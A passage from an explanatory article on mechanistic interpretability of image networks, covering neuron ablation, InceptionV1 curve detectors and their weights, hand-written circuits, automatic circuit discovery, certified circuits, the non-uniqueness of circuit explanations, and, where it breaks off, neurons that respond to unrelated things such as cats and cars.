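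The later paper on individual units reports that, in a generator of church scenes, removing the 20 neurons that best matched trees cut tree pixels by 53.3 percent. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, and the buildings were otherwise unchanged. Activating 20 door neurons added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each one. Activating the same neurons at the same strength added almost no doors to trees or the sky, so later layers can cancel their effect. A neuron's effect therefore depends partly on the activity of other neurons.

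Ablation can also improve a generator's images. Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes picking 20 neurons for which the images that activated them most had visible flaws, then set those neurons to zero. A standard measure of the generated images' distance from real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random neurons left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from the choice of neurons.

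*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that raising the activity of units selective for a category biased a model that recognises images towards perceiving that category.

### Redundant neurons

A neuron can be important even if removing it on its own changes nothing. Suppose two neurons each output 1 when a picture shows a wheel, and a later neuron recognises a car if their sum is at least 1. Removing either one has no effect because the other still supplies the 1, but removing both stops the network from recognising the car. Testing one neuron at a time would give both an importance of zero.

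*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some neurons that mattered for most classes, some that mattered for a few and some that did not matter at all. It also found that different neurons represent some of the same features. A neuron that seems not to matter may therefore be unused, or another neuron may represent the same features.

Removing several blocks together can reveal effects that don't appear when each is removed alone. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision network, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Across three network sizes and two types of block, the ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. Large disturbances could compound in this way regardless of what the blocks compute, so the researchers again compared the removals with shuffled changes of the same size. For the six attention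 blocks, the shuffled changes lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, which suggests that most of the 20.6-point loss came from removing what the blocks had computed together.

Testing every group of neurons is impossible, because 512 neurons already form more than 130,000 pairs. The group that matters may not consist of whole neurons either. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) studied a network that reports either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Removing single directions that carried information about motion or colour lowered accuracy by less than 0.5 percent. Only removing larger sets revealed what the network relied on.

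Later layers can also compensate for neurons that have been switched off. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this self-repair in language models, where its extent varies between inputs. They compare it with recovery in zebra finches, which stop singing normally when researchers briefly silence one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it.

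### From damage to function

A large drop in accuracy shows that a network depends on a neuron, but not what the neuron does. Accuracy on the bedroom class would fall whether the "bed neuron" detects beds, pillows or folded cloth. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what operation a component performs and to predict what else should and should not change when they alter it.

In many vision transformers, a few patches in plain areas of the picture acquire vectors with very large values. Other patches attend strongly to these artefacts, which makes the network's attention maps noisy. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) removed the artefacts by training networks with extra vectors, called registers, that do not belong to any patch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that cause the artefacts.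 In OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, they found fewer than ten neurons in one MLP layer that were consistently very active at the artefacts.

Setting these register neurons to zero lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 percent, but that drop alone does not show that they detect something important for recognising objects. Jiang and colleagues moved the neurons' activity instead of removing it. For each neuron, they copied its highest activation to a chosen patch and set it to zero everywhere else. The artefact moved to that patch. Copying the same high activations into random neurons did not move the artefact, so the effect depends on the register neurons' outgoing weights and not only on the size of the activation.

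They then added an empty extra vector to the network's input and moved the activity into it. The artefacts disappeared from the picture, and accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent. The network therefore needs the large values somewhere, but not in any particular patch. On one dataset, the same change to DINOv2 raised the success rate of a method that locates objects without labels from 32.2 to 53.8 percent, close to the 56.2 percent for a version trained with registers.

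Jiang and colleagues conclude that register neurons have a role unrelated to any particular image feature, so comparing their activations with image content cannot reveal it. A labelling method might call such a neuron a detector of plain background because it is active there, but that label would miss what the neuron does. The researchers mostly studied two networks, and they note that attention layers or position vectors may also help to create the artefacts.

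## The curve detectors, read from the weights

A network's weights show how it computes a neuron's activation, which ablation does not. Researchers have read the weights most thoroughly for ten neurons in InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves. Olah and colleagues considered curve detectors a useful test case because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubt.

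### The family

The ten neurons are in layer mixed3b, the fifth layer of the network by the researchers' count. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. If one neuron responds to the top of a circle, others respond to its sides and bottom. Together they cover the full range of orientations except for two wide gaps. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill these gaps. Later work also found curve detectors in the gaps that are made of several neurons each.

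Olah and colleagues exclude some similar neurons from the curve detector family, such as those that use curves to detect circles, spirals or S-shapes. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the family more uniform than the rest of the layer.

### How the neurons respond

The researchers first tested the neurons without looking at their weights. They focused on one of the ten, number 379, because some tests needed a lot of manual work.

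Feature visualization of neuron 379 produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded differences between the images. Many of the photographs that most excite the neuron show clocks, but the visualizations count against it being a clock detector. They also count against it responding equally strongly to curves and something else, though it could still respond more weakly to a second feature.

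The researchers sampled photographs from the neuron's whole range of activations. The neuron is active in about 11 percent of cases. Curves like the synthesised ones activate it most strongly, while curves that are too flat, slightly turned or broken by an angle activate it weakly. Straight lines leave the input to its ReLU near zero, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees make that input strongly negative. The response therefore weakens as curves differ more from the synthesised ones, unlike that of the ResNet-50 neuron that responds most strongly to skiing and less strongly to dogs.

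One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. Patches with different labels had clearly different activations. However, the sample contained equal numbers of patches from each band of activation, so strong responses were heavily overrepresented. In the full dataset, nearly all patches produce zero or weak activations, including most of those that would count as curves.

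By a simple count, the neuron misses most curves, just as Gale and colleagues' monarch neuron missed most monarchs. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling mistakes, which can outnumber the real cases when something is rare, so they did not publish precision and recall.

The researchers then weighted each patch by its activation instead of counting all patches equally. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on 100 patches and 15 on another 10. The 10 strong responses are only 9 percent of all responses, but they account for 150 of the 250 units of activation, or 60 percent. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of neuron 379's activation. The weighting makes sense because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so a large activation has a proportionally large effect. But the researchers chose this measure after the plain count had given an unfavourable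 result, and patches with other labels still account for 45 percent of the activation.

Some of those patches may contain curves that the labeller overlooked. To check, the researchers calculated the contribution of each neuron in the previous layer by multiplying its activation by its weight to neuron 379, then synthesised images from the combined contributions. Many of these images showed faint curves. This is weaker evidence of overlooked curves than it seems, because the neurons with the largest weights detect lines and smaller curves, so the images would tend to contain curves even if those neurons had responded to noise.

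### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs don't come with labels for radius or orientation, so the researchers drew curves and varied both. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. A drawn curve has no clock face, fur or background, so none of these can cause the high activation. Changing the curve's colour or filling it in made little difference, and the neurons responded to a wide range of radii.

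The researchers tested whether neurons that respond to so many radii would respond to any shape with the right orientation. They drew angles and rounded the corners step by step until the angles became arcs. The neurons responded weakly when one side of an angle lined up with part of their preferred curve, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. They also responded somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, so their preference for curves is a matter of degree.

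The drawings also showed that changes in radius or orientation barely visible to a person sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve detector" describes the general pattern accurately, but it is not enough to predict the exact activation for a given curve.

In the last of these tests, the researchers rotated photographs that excite one curve neuron. Its activation fell along a smooth, bell-shaped curve while the neuron with the next orientation became active. The colours and textures stayed the same, so the neurons must differ in the orientation they prefer. If the ten neurons detected ten different objects with curved outlines, rotating a photograph would not activate them in turn.

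Olah and colleagues accept that such tests can't rule out a rare second stimulus that also activates the neuron. Reading the weights is a different kind of check, because the neuron would need connections that make it respond to that stimulus.

### From edges to arcs

Neurons in the first layer detect short edges in a particular position, with a particular side dark. Some neurons in the second layer add the outputs of first-layer neurons that detect the same edge with opposite sides dark, so they respond whichever side is dark. This is one reason the curve neurons tolerate changes in brightness. The third layer combines edges into lines and very small curves, and the fourth contains larger curves. The curve neurons of mixed3b get most of their input from these earlier curve and line detectors.

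A neuron in mixed3b takes input from a 5 by 5 window of positions in the previous layer, so 25 weights connect it to each earlier neuron. Olah and colleagues found that when the earlier neuron detects small curves of a similar orientation, the positive weights form an arc, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron responds to a small piece of curve at each point along a larger one. When the earlier neuron detects curves of the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

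The following weights are invented, but they have this structure. The later neuron detects the top of a circle. One earlier neuron detects small arcs that bulge upwards like the top of a circle (aligned), and the other detects small arcs that bulge downwards (opposed):

| Row of the window | Weights from the aligned neuron | Weights from the opposed neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 0, 2, 3, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −3, −2, 0 |
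| 2 | 1, −1, −1, −1, 1 | −1, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| 3 to 5 | all 0 | all 0 |

The bias is −4. Four pictures show what the weights do:

- **A matching arc.** The aligned neuron outputs 1 at the five positions along the arc and the opposed neuron outputs 0. The sum is 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9, and the activation is 9 − 4 = 5.
- **A straight line along the top row.** A line is halfway between the two kinds of arc, so both earlier neurons respond weakly, say with 0.4 at each position in the row. Their contributions are 2.8 and −2.8, which cancel. With the bias, the result is −4, and ReLU turns it into 0.
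- **An opposed arc through the middle of the top row.** The opposed neuron outputs 1 at three positions and contributes −7. The result is −11, which again becomes 0.
- **A texture of small upward arcs.** The aligned neuron outputs 1 everywhere. The three negative weights inside the arc reduce the sum from 9 to 6, and the activation is 2.

In the real network, the cancellation for straight lines is incomplete, which fits the weak responses to edges. The weights also explain why an angle excites the neuron a little, since each side lines up with one part of the arc. Curve neurons in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves in the opposite orientation, but those in mixed3b do not, as one would expect if opposed curves inhibit them.

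The real pattern is less clean, because each curve neuron also has many small weights from other neurons, and Olah and colleagues don't know what these do. In this part of InceptionV1, the network compresses the previous layer's channels into a smaller number, applies a ReLU, and then applies the 5 by 5 filter. Olah and colleagues multiplied the compression weights and the filter weights together as if the ReLU weren't there, so the resulting 25 weights only approximate what the network computes.

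### The same circuit, rotated

The ten curve neurons have nearly the same wiring, turned to different angles. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance, a term from mathematics. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some set,

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of the ten neurons' activations at one position, and g is a rotation, which turns the image around that position on the left and moves the activations along the list on the right. Suppose the ten orientations were spaced 36 degrees apart and an image gave the activations (0, 1, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Turning the image by 36 degrees would give (0, 0, 1, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

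For this to happen, the weights must have the same symmetry. If W(a → b) is the set of weights from earlier neuron a to later neuron b, and T turns a neuron into its rotated counterpart, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

with the 5 by 5 window turned as well. To convert the invented neuron above into one that detects the right side of a circle, one would turn its weights a quarter turn clockwise and connect them to earlier neurons that detect small arcs on the right. If both layers had ten evenly spaced orientations, there would be 100 sets of weights between them, but only the angle between the two neurons would matter, so a person would have to understand just ten sets.

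The rotational symmetry in InceptionV1 is only approximate. A square window fits exactly onto itself only after quarter turns, some orientations are missing, and one neuron in a family may have a connection that the others lack. Someone who studies one neuron and assumes the rest are copies would miss such a difference. Olah and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four curve neurons at quarter turns from one another, which they picked because the weights were clean and the spacing even.

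The pattern extends beyond curves. The neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other also form a rotated family. One group of earlier neurons excites each of them on one side of its window, another group excites it on the other side, and the two sides rotate with the neuron's orientation. Some colour detectors form families that differ by hue, and deeper in the network many neurons come in mirrored pairs, such as the left-facing and right-facing dog-head detectors.

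The next layer can also remove the dependence on orientation. A circle detector is excited by neurons that detect the top of a circle at the top of its window, by neurons that detect the right side on the right, and so on around the ring. If the image rotates, different curve neurons respond, but the total excitation stays about the same. Besides showing this symmetry, the weights are evidence that the network uses these neurons as curve detectors, since it combines them to detect a circle.

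Olah and colleagues predicted that if curve detectors in InceptionV1 are rotated copies of one template, a network built to contain rotated copies should learn the same template. They trained such a network on ImageNet, forcing half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotations and the other half to ignore rotation. It classified very badly because they had not tuned it, but it learned curve detectors, along with counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for object boundaries and parted fur. Since the design guarantees rotated copies, the evidence is only that training again produced a curve as the template. The researchers judged the match by how similar the features looked, which is less strict than the tests they had applied to the original neurons.

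### Neurons written by hand

If the explanation is right, someone should be able to use it to build a curve detector without any training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. They wrote the weights of an artificial network themselves, following the steps from edges to lines to small curves to large ones, rather than copying them from InceptionV1. In the slides of *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes the method as a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, too many to choose one at a time, but the program could set them because a few rules, repeated for each orientation, determine nearly all of them.

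Cammarata and colleagues then showed the same drawn curves to the hand-written neurons and the originals, and found that the hand-written neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is a more demanding test than explaining the weights after the fact, because a person can come up with an explanation for almost any pattern of positive and negative weights, but a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working detector.

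The test shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce the observed responses to drawn curves. It can't show that InceptionV1 uses only that algorithm, because different weights can produce the same responses to a limited set of pictures. For example, if the original neuron also had a connection that made it respond to a certain kind of fur, the two networks would still respond the same way to every drawn curve. The claim that they work in the same way depends on the hand-written weights matching the readings of the trained weights, and both omit the many small weights.

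The hand-written version is known to be less robust to colour and texture than the original, so the explanation covers shape better than it covers the neuron's tolerance for everything else in a photograph. Close agreement on drawings is therefore limited evidence about what would happen if the hand-written neurons replaced the originals inside InceptionV1. The later layers would then receive the hand-written neurons' activations on photographs, which contain colour and texture, and the network's accuracy could fall. Only a comparison of accuracy before and after the replacement would measure how much of the neurons' contribution the explanation captures.

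The researchers also could not explain an effect in the original neurons that they call combing. Curve neurons respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles, like the marks around a clock face. This may be because many curves in photographs have such lines, as wheels have spokes. Alternatively, the lines may help the network detect fur, or increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings. Or combing may be a useless by-product of how the network builds its line detectors. The researchers did not favour any of these explanations.

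In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah presented the rewritten circuit as the last in a long series of tests that the curve detectors had passed. He also warned that until researchers understand how networks pack features into overlapping directions, behaviour nobody has seen could suddenly appear.

### How far the case extends

The curve circuit ends at a neuron, so it does not explain how the network gets from its input to its output. Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that it is therefore not an end-to-end circuit. We can know how InceptionV1 detects a curve without knowing how much curves contribute to the score for "beagle". Olah does report an effect on the output for the dog-head circuit, where removing the neuron for a head and neck facing right made the network misclassify animals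 that face right.

The ten curve neurons are about 1 percent of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers and 0.1 percent of the whole network. The researchers expected to spend a week on them but spent months. The remaining neurons would not necessarily take a thousand times as long, because most of the time went into details and developing methods, and the researchers say they understood the basics at first glance. The hand-written version also required an account of hundreds of earlier neurons, many of which serve other circuits too. In his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. The team had tested few of these nearly as thoroughly as the curve neurons, and had studied some for only a few minutes. He added that nobody fully understood any network of realistic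 size.

Curves are also an easy case. Their detectors form only a few layers from the pixels, so a person can trace every connection back to the image. A computer can draw curves by varying two numbers. Vision scientists already suspected that brains contain curve detectors, so the researchers knew what to look for. They could also check each neuron against its rotated copies. Most of these advantages disappear in deeper layers. Olah and colleagues suggest testing dog-head neurons with heads rendered from a three-dimensional model, but heads vary in breed, pose, fur and lighting, which a few numbers can't fully describe.

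Interpretation becomes harder one layer after mixed3b, where one neuron seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. The photographs that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The researchers decided that the neuron was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and called the case a good example of how subjective such judgements can be.

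## Finding circuits automatically

Working out the circuit behind ten curve neurons took researchers months. Automatic circuit discovery replaces much of that work with a search. A researcher chooses something to explain, either one neuron's activation or a behaviour of the whole network, such as recognising zebras. A computer scores the parts of the network by how much they affect the chosen activation or behaviour, discards those with low scores and tests whether the remaining parts still produce it. A person still has to determine what each remaining part does.

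### What makes a good circuit

The parts of a circuit can be neurons or connections. Suppose a wheel neuron contributes to the scores for both "car" and "bicycle". A circuit of neurons for "car" includes the wheel neuron but does not show which of its connections matters. A circuit of connections includes only its link to "car". This is more precise but makes the search much longer, since two layers of 100 neurons can have 10,000 connections between them. Some methods, such as the one in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), search for links between learned directions instead. All of these methods must give the discarded parts replacement values, as in ablation.

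Take a network with six connections, which form three routes from the image to the score for "car":

- image → wheel neuron → car
- image → window neuron → car
- image → sky neuron → car

Each neuron outputs 1 if its object is visible and 0 otherwise. The network classifies a photograph as a car if it receives a total of at least 1 from the wheel and window neurons. The weight from the sky neuron is zero, and discarded connections carry 0. Every test photograph of a car shows both wheels and windows, and the other test photographs show neither.

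A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour on its own. It is complete if it contains everything the network uses for that behaviour, so removing the circuit from the network removes the behaviour. It is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts.

| Routes kept | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, window and sky | yes | yes | no |
| Wheel and window | yes | yes | no |
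| Wheel only | yes | no | yes |
| Window only | yes | no | yes |

No circuit in this network meets all three requirements, because the wheel and window routes back each other up. A search for a small faithful circuit will miss one of them, depending on the order in which it tests connections. If it tests the wheel connections first, it discards them and must then keep the window route.

Removing parts one at a time can also leave too many. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish several grades of minimality using a small logic circuit with inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six signals with XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

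x₂, x₁, x₁, (x₁ XOR x₂), (x₁ XOR x₂), 0

The repeated signals cancel, so the output always equals x₂, and the first signal alone would be enough to produce it. But a search that tries removing one signal at a time discards only the constant 0 and then stops with five signals, because removing one member of a cancelling pair leaves the other uncancelled. Those five are locally minimal, meaning that no single part can be removed. A stricter requirement is that no group of parts can be removed, and the strictest is that no smaller faithful circuit exists. Repeated passes over n parts can take around n² tests and still guarantee only local minimality.

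### Early searches for one neuron's circuit

Many methods save time by estimating the effect of a removal from the slope of the output. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, scored kernels, the blocks of weights that connect one channel to another. If a kernel contributes a at some position and the chosen neuron's activation is f, the score is the average over positions of

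|a · ∂f/∂a|

Each kernel's score approximates how much f would change if the kernel's contribution became zero. The method keeps the kernels with the highest scores and does not retrain the network. For one AlexNet neuron, it reduced 12,864 preceding kernels to 13, and the neuron's activations on 2,000 photographs still correlated highly with the original ones. The small circuit responded mainly to a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its window, a simpler pattern than the neuron's visualization suggested.

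Hamblin and colleagues also searched for circuits that preserve only part of a neuron's behaviour. One neuron responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. Searching with each set of images separately produced two circuits that shared much of the first layer but differed in later ones. When the researchers divided the same images at random, the two halves gave nearly the same circuit, so the difference came from what the images showed.

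Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) automated the sorting in *PURE*. For each of the 100 images that most activated a neuron, they multiplied every activation in the previous layer by the slope of the neuron's response to it, to show which earlier neurons produced the response. They then grouped the images by these contributions and treated each group as a separate "virtual neuron". One ResNet-50 neuron split into a lipstick detector and a boar detector. Measured with CLIP, the groups were more distinct than groups based on the layer's activations. However, the grouping method always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so a split alone does not show that a neuron has two functions.

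### Connections in vision transformers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched vision transformers for circuits of connections among MLP blocks and attention heads (the attention operations that run in parallel within a layer). Each component adds its output to a running total, from which later components take their input. A component's input is therefore a sum of earlier contributions, and each contribution counts as one connection.

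Their method, Vi-CD, uses pairs of images. One is a photograph x of the chosen class. The other, x̃, is a copy in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. If r_u(x) is component u's contribution on picture x, a later component receives

(sum of r_u(x) over connections in the circuit) + (sum of r_u(x̃) over all other connections)

The search starts with every connection in the circuit and tests them one at a time. A connection stays out if moving it out of the circuit lowers the score for the class by less than a set threshold. To limit the number of tests, the researchers gave all the heads in a layer a shared input.

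Both images have the same background, so a connection that carries only background information makes little difference and is left out of the circuit. This keeps the circuit focused on the object, but the circuit will not show whether the network relies on the background to recognise the class.

The researchers tested a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and an OpenCLIP model, using 128 correctly classified images for each circuit. They compared Vi-CD with random removal and two methods that estimate each connection's effect from slopes. EAP uses a single slope, while EAP-IG averages slopes over several steps between the two images. On ViT-B, Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10 percent of the connections. Comparably accurate circuits from EAP-IG were about ten times as large, and EAP did little better than random removal.

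This test measures accuracy only on images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that pushed every image towards "zebra" would also do well. When Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits for two classes, the merged circuit could distinguish between those classes without further training, which is some evidence against such a crude mechanism.

They also repeated the search 20 times per class with different sets of 128 images. The overlap between circuits, measured by intersection over union, was 0.6 to 0.8. At an overlap of 0.6, two circuits with 100 connections each have 75 in common. The researchers attribute the differences to redundancy in the network, and suggest that a search samples from many plausible circuits rather than finding a single true one. But the overlap rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128, so some of the variation comes from having too few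 examples.

### Using a circuit to block an attack

Żukowska and colleagues then tested whether they could use their circuits to change a model's behaviour. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word such as "orange" to a photograph, and the model classifies the picture by the word instead of the object. To find the circuit behind this error, they used the photograph with the word as x and the one without it as x̃. For each component in the circuit, they calculated the average difference between its outputs on the two versions, which gave them a direction. They then steered the model by subtracting that direction whenever it appeared in the component's output.

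| Placement of the text | Successful attacks, before → after | Accuracy on clean photographs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The table uses the steering strength that cuts successful attacks by 90 percent, so their fall partly reflects that choice. The small loss of accuracy under the first two defences is more informative. Steering an equal number of connections outside the circuit did not reduce successful attacks until the model's accuracy had badly deteriorated.

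The control result was less clear in a test where the model had to match pictures with captions, some of which had added words about weapons. Steering with weapon circuits reduced the rate of wrongly retrieved captions from 11.7 to about 5 percent, but steering random connections also reduced it, to about 9 percent. Nearly half of the improvement could therefore come from any disturbance to the network.

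### When the example images change

If circuits depend on the example images, a researcher can keep only the parts that appear almost regardless of which examples the search uses. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a guarantee. Their method can be added to any search that turns a set of examples into a circuit:

1. Start with a set of images of one class, 50 in the main vision experiments.
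2. Delete each image with probability 0.6, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
3. Keep a neuron if the search selects it in more than 95 percent of runs, and reject it if the search leaves it out in more than 95 percent. The method abstains on all other neurons, which also stay out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers a number r of changes to the image set, where each change adds, removes or replaces one image. If τ is the required share of runs and p the probability of deletion, then

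r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. The reason is that 60 percent of runs delete the changed image anyway and are unaffected, so one change can shift a neuron's share by at most 40 points. A neuron above 95 percent stays above 55 percent and keeps its majority. With two changes, only 36 percent of runs delete both images, and the majority is no longer safe.

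Anani and colleagues prove that the majority decision on each certified neuron does not flip, which is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays the same with 99.9 percent confidence. A neuron whose share fell to 56 percent would keep its majority but fail the 95 percent requirement, so it would be missing from a circuit certified on the new images.

In the main experiments, the researchers found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101. The underlying search ranked 3,840 neurons by their relevance to the class and kept the top share in each layer. They set all the other neurons to zero and measured accuracy on images of the circuit's class, both on ImageNet and on four collections of unusual images. The table shows each method at its most accurate circuit size:

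| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit (share of neurons) | Certified circuit (share of neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the 1,000 categories | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

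The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate, but they are not faithful in the sense defined above. If a circuit is right on 94 percent of ImageNet-A images and the full network is right on 7 percent, the two must disagree on at least 87 percent. A circuit can score highly on its own class without recognising it; one that labelled every image "crocodile" would be right on every crocodile image. The ImageNet-O result has a similar problem, because a circuit can score on those images only by naming a category that they do not show. These results are better evidence that the circuits favour their class than that they describe how the full network recognises it.

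The improvement also depends on the network and on how neurons are ranked. With two other ranking methods, certification raised ImageNet accuracy by only one or two points. On a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points. Guarantees that cover more changes need more images. Circuits guaranteed for 59 changes still beat the ordinary ones when there were 1,000 images per class, but did much worse than them when there were 50.

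Stable circuits, like stable labels, can still be wrong. For the class "digital watch", the method abstained mostly on neurons that respond to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with watches. It can abstain on these neurons only if some of the examples lack those things.

Hadad and colleagues offer a guarantee of faithfulness. They use software that proves properties of neural networks to check that a fixed circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's for every image in a small region around the examples. In their experiments, circuits that had passed ordinary tests on sample images could fail after tiny changes to the pixels. Such proofs are demanding and, as Anani and colleagues point out, have so far covered only small networks and datasets.

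### Several answers that pass the same tests

A search for circuits may not have a unique answer, even with unlimited examples and perfect accuracy. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether circuits and their interpretations are identifiable in networks small enough to check every possibility.

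A network that computes XOR with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have two readings. Its inputs a and b are 0 or 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 0.5), output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| Inputs that are 1 | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One possible interpretation is that h₁ detects "at least one", counting as true from 1 upwards, and h₂ detects "both", counting as true only at 1.5. Another is that h₁ detects "both", because it reaches 2 only then, and h₂ detects "at least one". Both interpretations fit every row, and in both the output means "at least one but not both".

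Setting both inputs to 0 and forcing h₁ to 1 can distinguish the two readings. On the first reading, "at least one" becomes true, so the output should switch on. On the second, "both" is still false, so the output should not change. The network outputs 3, which supports the first reading.

More than one explanation of a network can pass intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons and tested every circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They counted a placement only if it responded correctly when they swapped activations between inputs, as in the test above. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm.

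Some of the 85 circuits differ by only one connection, so they are not 85 unrelated mechanisms. Choosing the simplest circuit did not reliably resolve the ambiguity. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

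*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" only for faithful circuits that share few connections. The wheel and window routes share no connections. The circuits of Żukowska and colleagues are a milder case, with overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces the problem to two causes with different remedies. Sometimes there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, and stricter limits on what counts as an explanation can help. Other times the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, and researchers need more targeted interventions to find them all.

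### What an intervention establishes

Ablation can show that a network depends on a part without showing what the part does. To determine what it does, researchers need an intervention for which competing explanations predict different results, as with h₁. Hu and colleagues add that establishing how the parts work together requires comparing interventions on different parts and combinations of parts.

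Their example is a mouse brain region that holds a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Either side could apparently maintain the plan and restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic reply to the identifiability problem, which is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts and controls behaviour. The defence against typographic attacks supports this view, since the reported results are averages over 20 circuits and steering worked without anyone deciding which circuit was the true one. Méloux and colleagues also compare rival circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics,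 which describe the same motion in different terms.

But those two formulations agree on every prediction, whereas rival circuits may agree only on the cases that researchers have tested. If a hedge hides a car's wheels, the window circuit correctly predicts that the network will recognise a car, and the wheel circuit does not. Removing the wheel circuit to stop the network from recognising cars would also fail, because the network would still recognise them by their windows.

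## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Circuits are much harder to read when their neurons respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, as Olah and colleagues pointed out in 2020. They had found such neurons in InceptionV1 and suspected that these arose because the network had too few neurons. That explanation persuaded much of the field, but in 2026 one of the researchers who had proposed it argued that the group had misread its evidence.

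### The cat-car neuron and the car circuit

The best-known example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 (4e:55), which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues concluded that these have no "subtle shared feature".

Olah and colleagues also describe a circuit in which a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels in the lower part of its patch and car windows in the upper part. In the next layer, this neuron feeds into several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than into another car detector. Because the network already had a neuron for cars alone before it mixed that signal with others, they inferred that the mixing was in some sense deliberate and saved neurons for more important tasks. They called this superposition.

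A small invented example shows how such a scheme could work. One neuron, p, outputs 1 for poodles and another, b, outputs 1 for beagles. An earlier car neuron excites both. Two neurons in the following layer then combine p and b in different ways:

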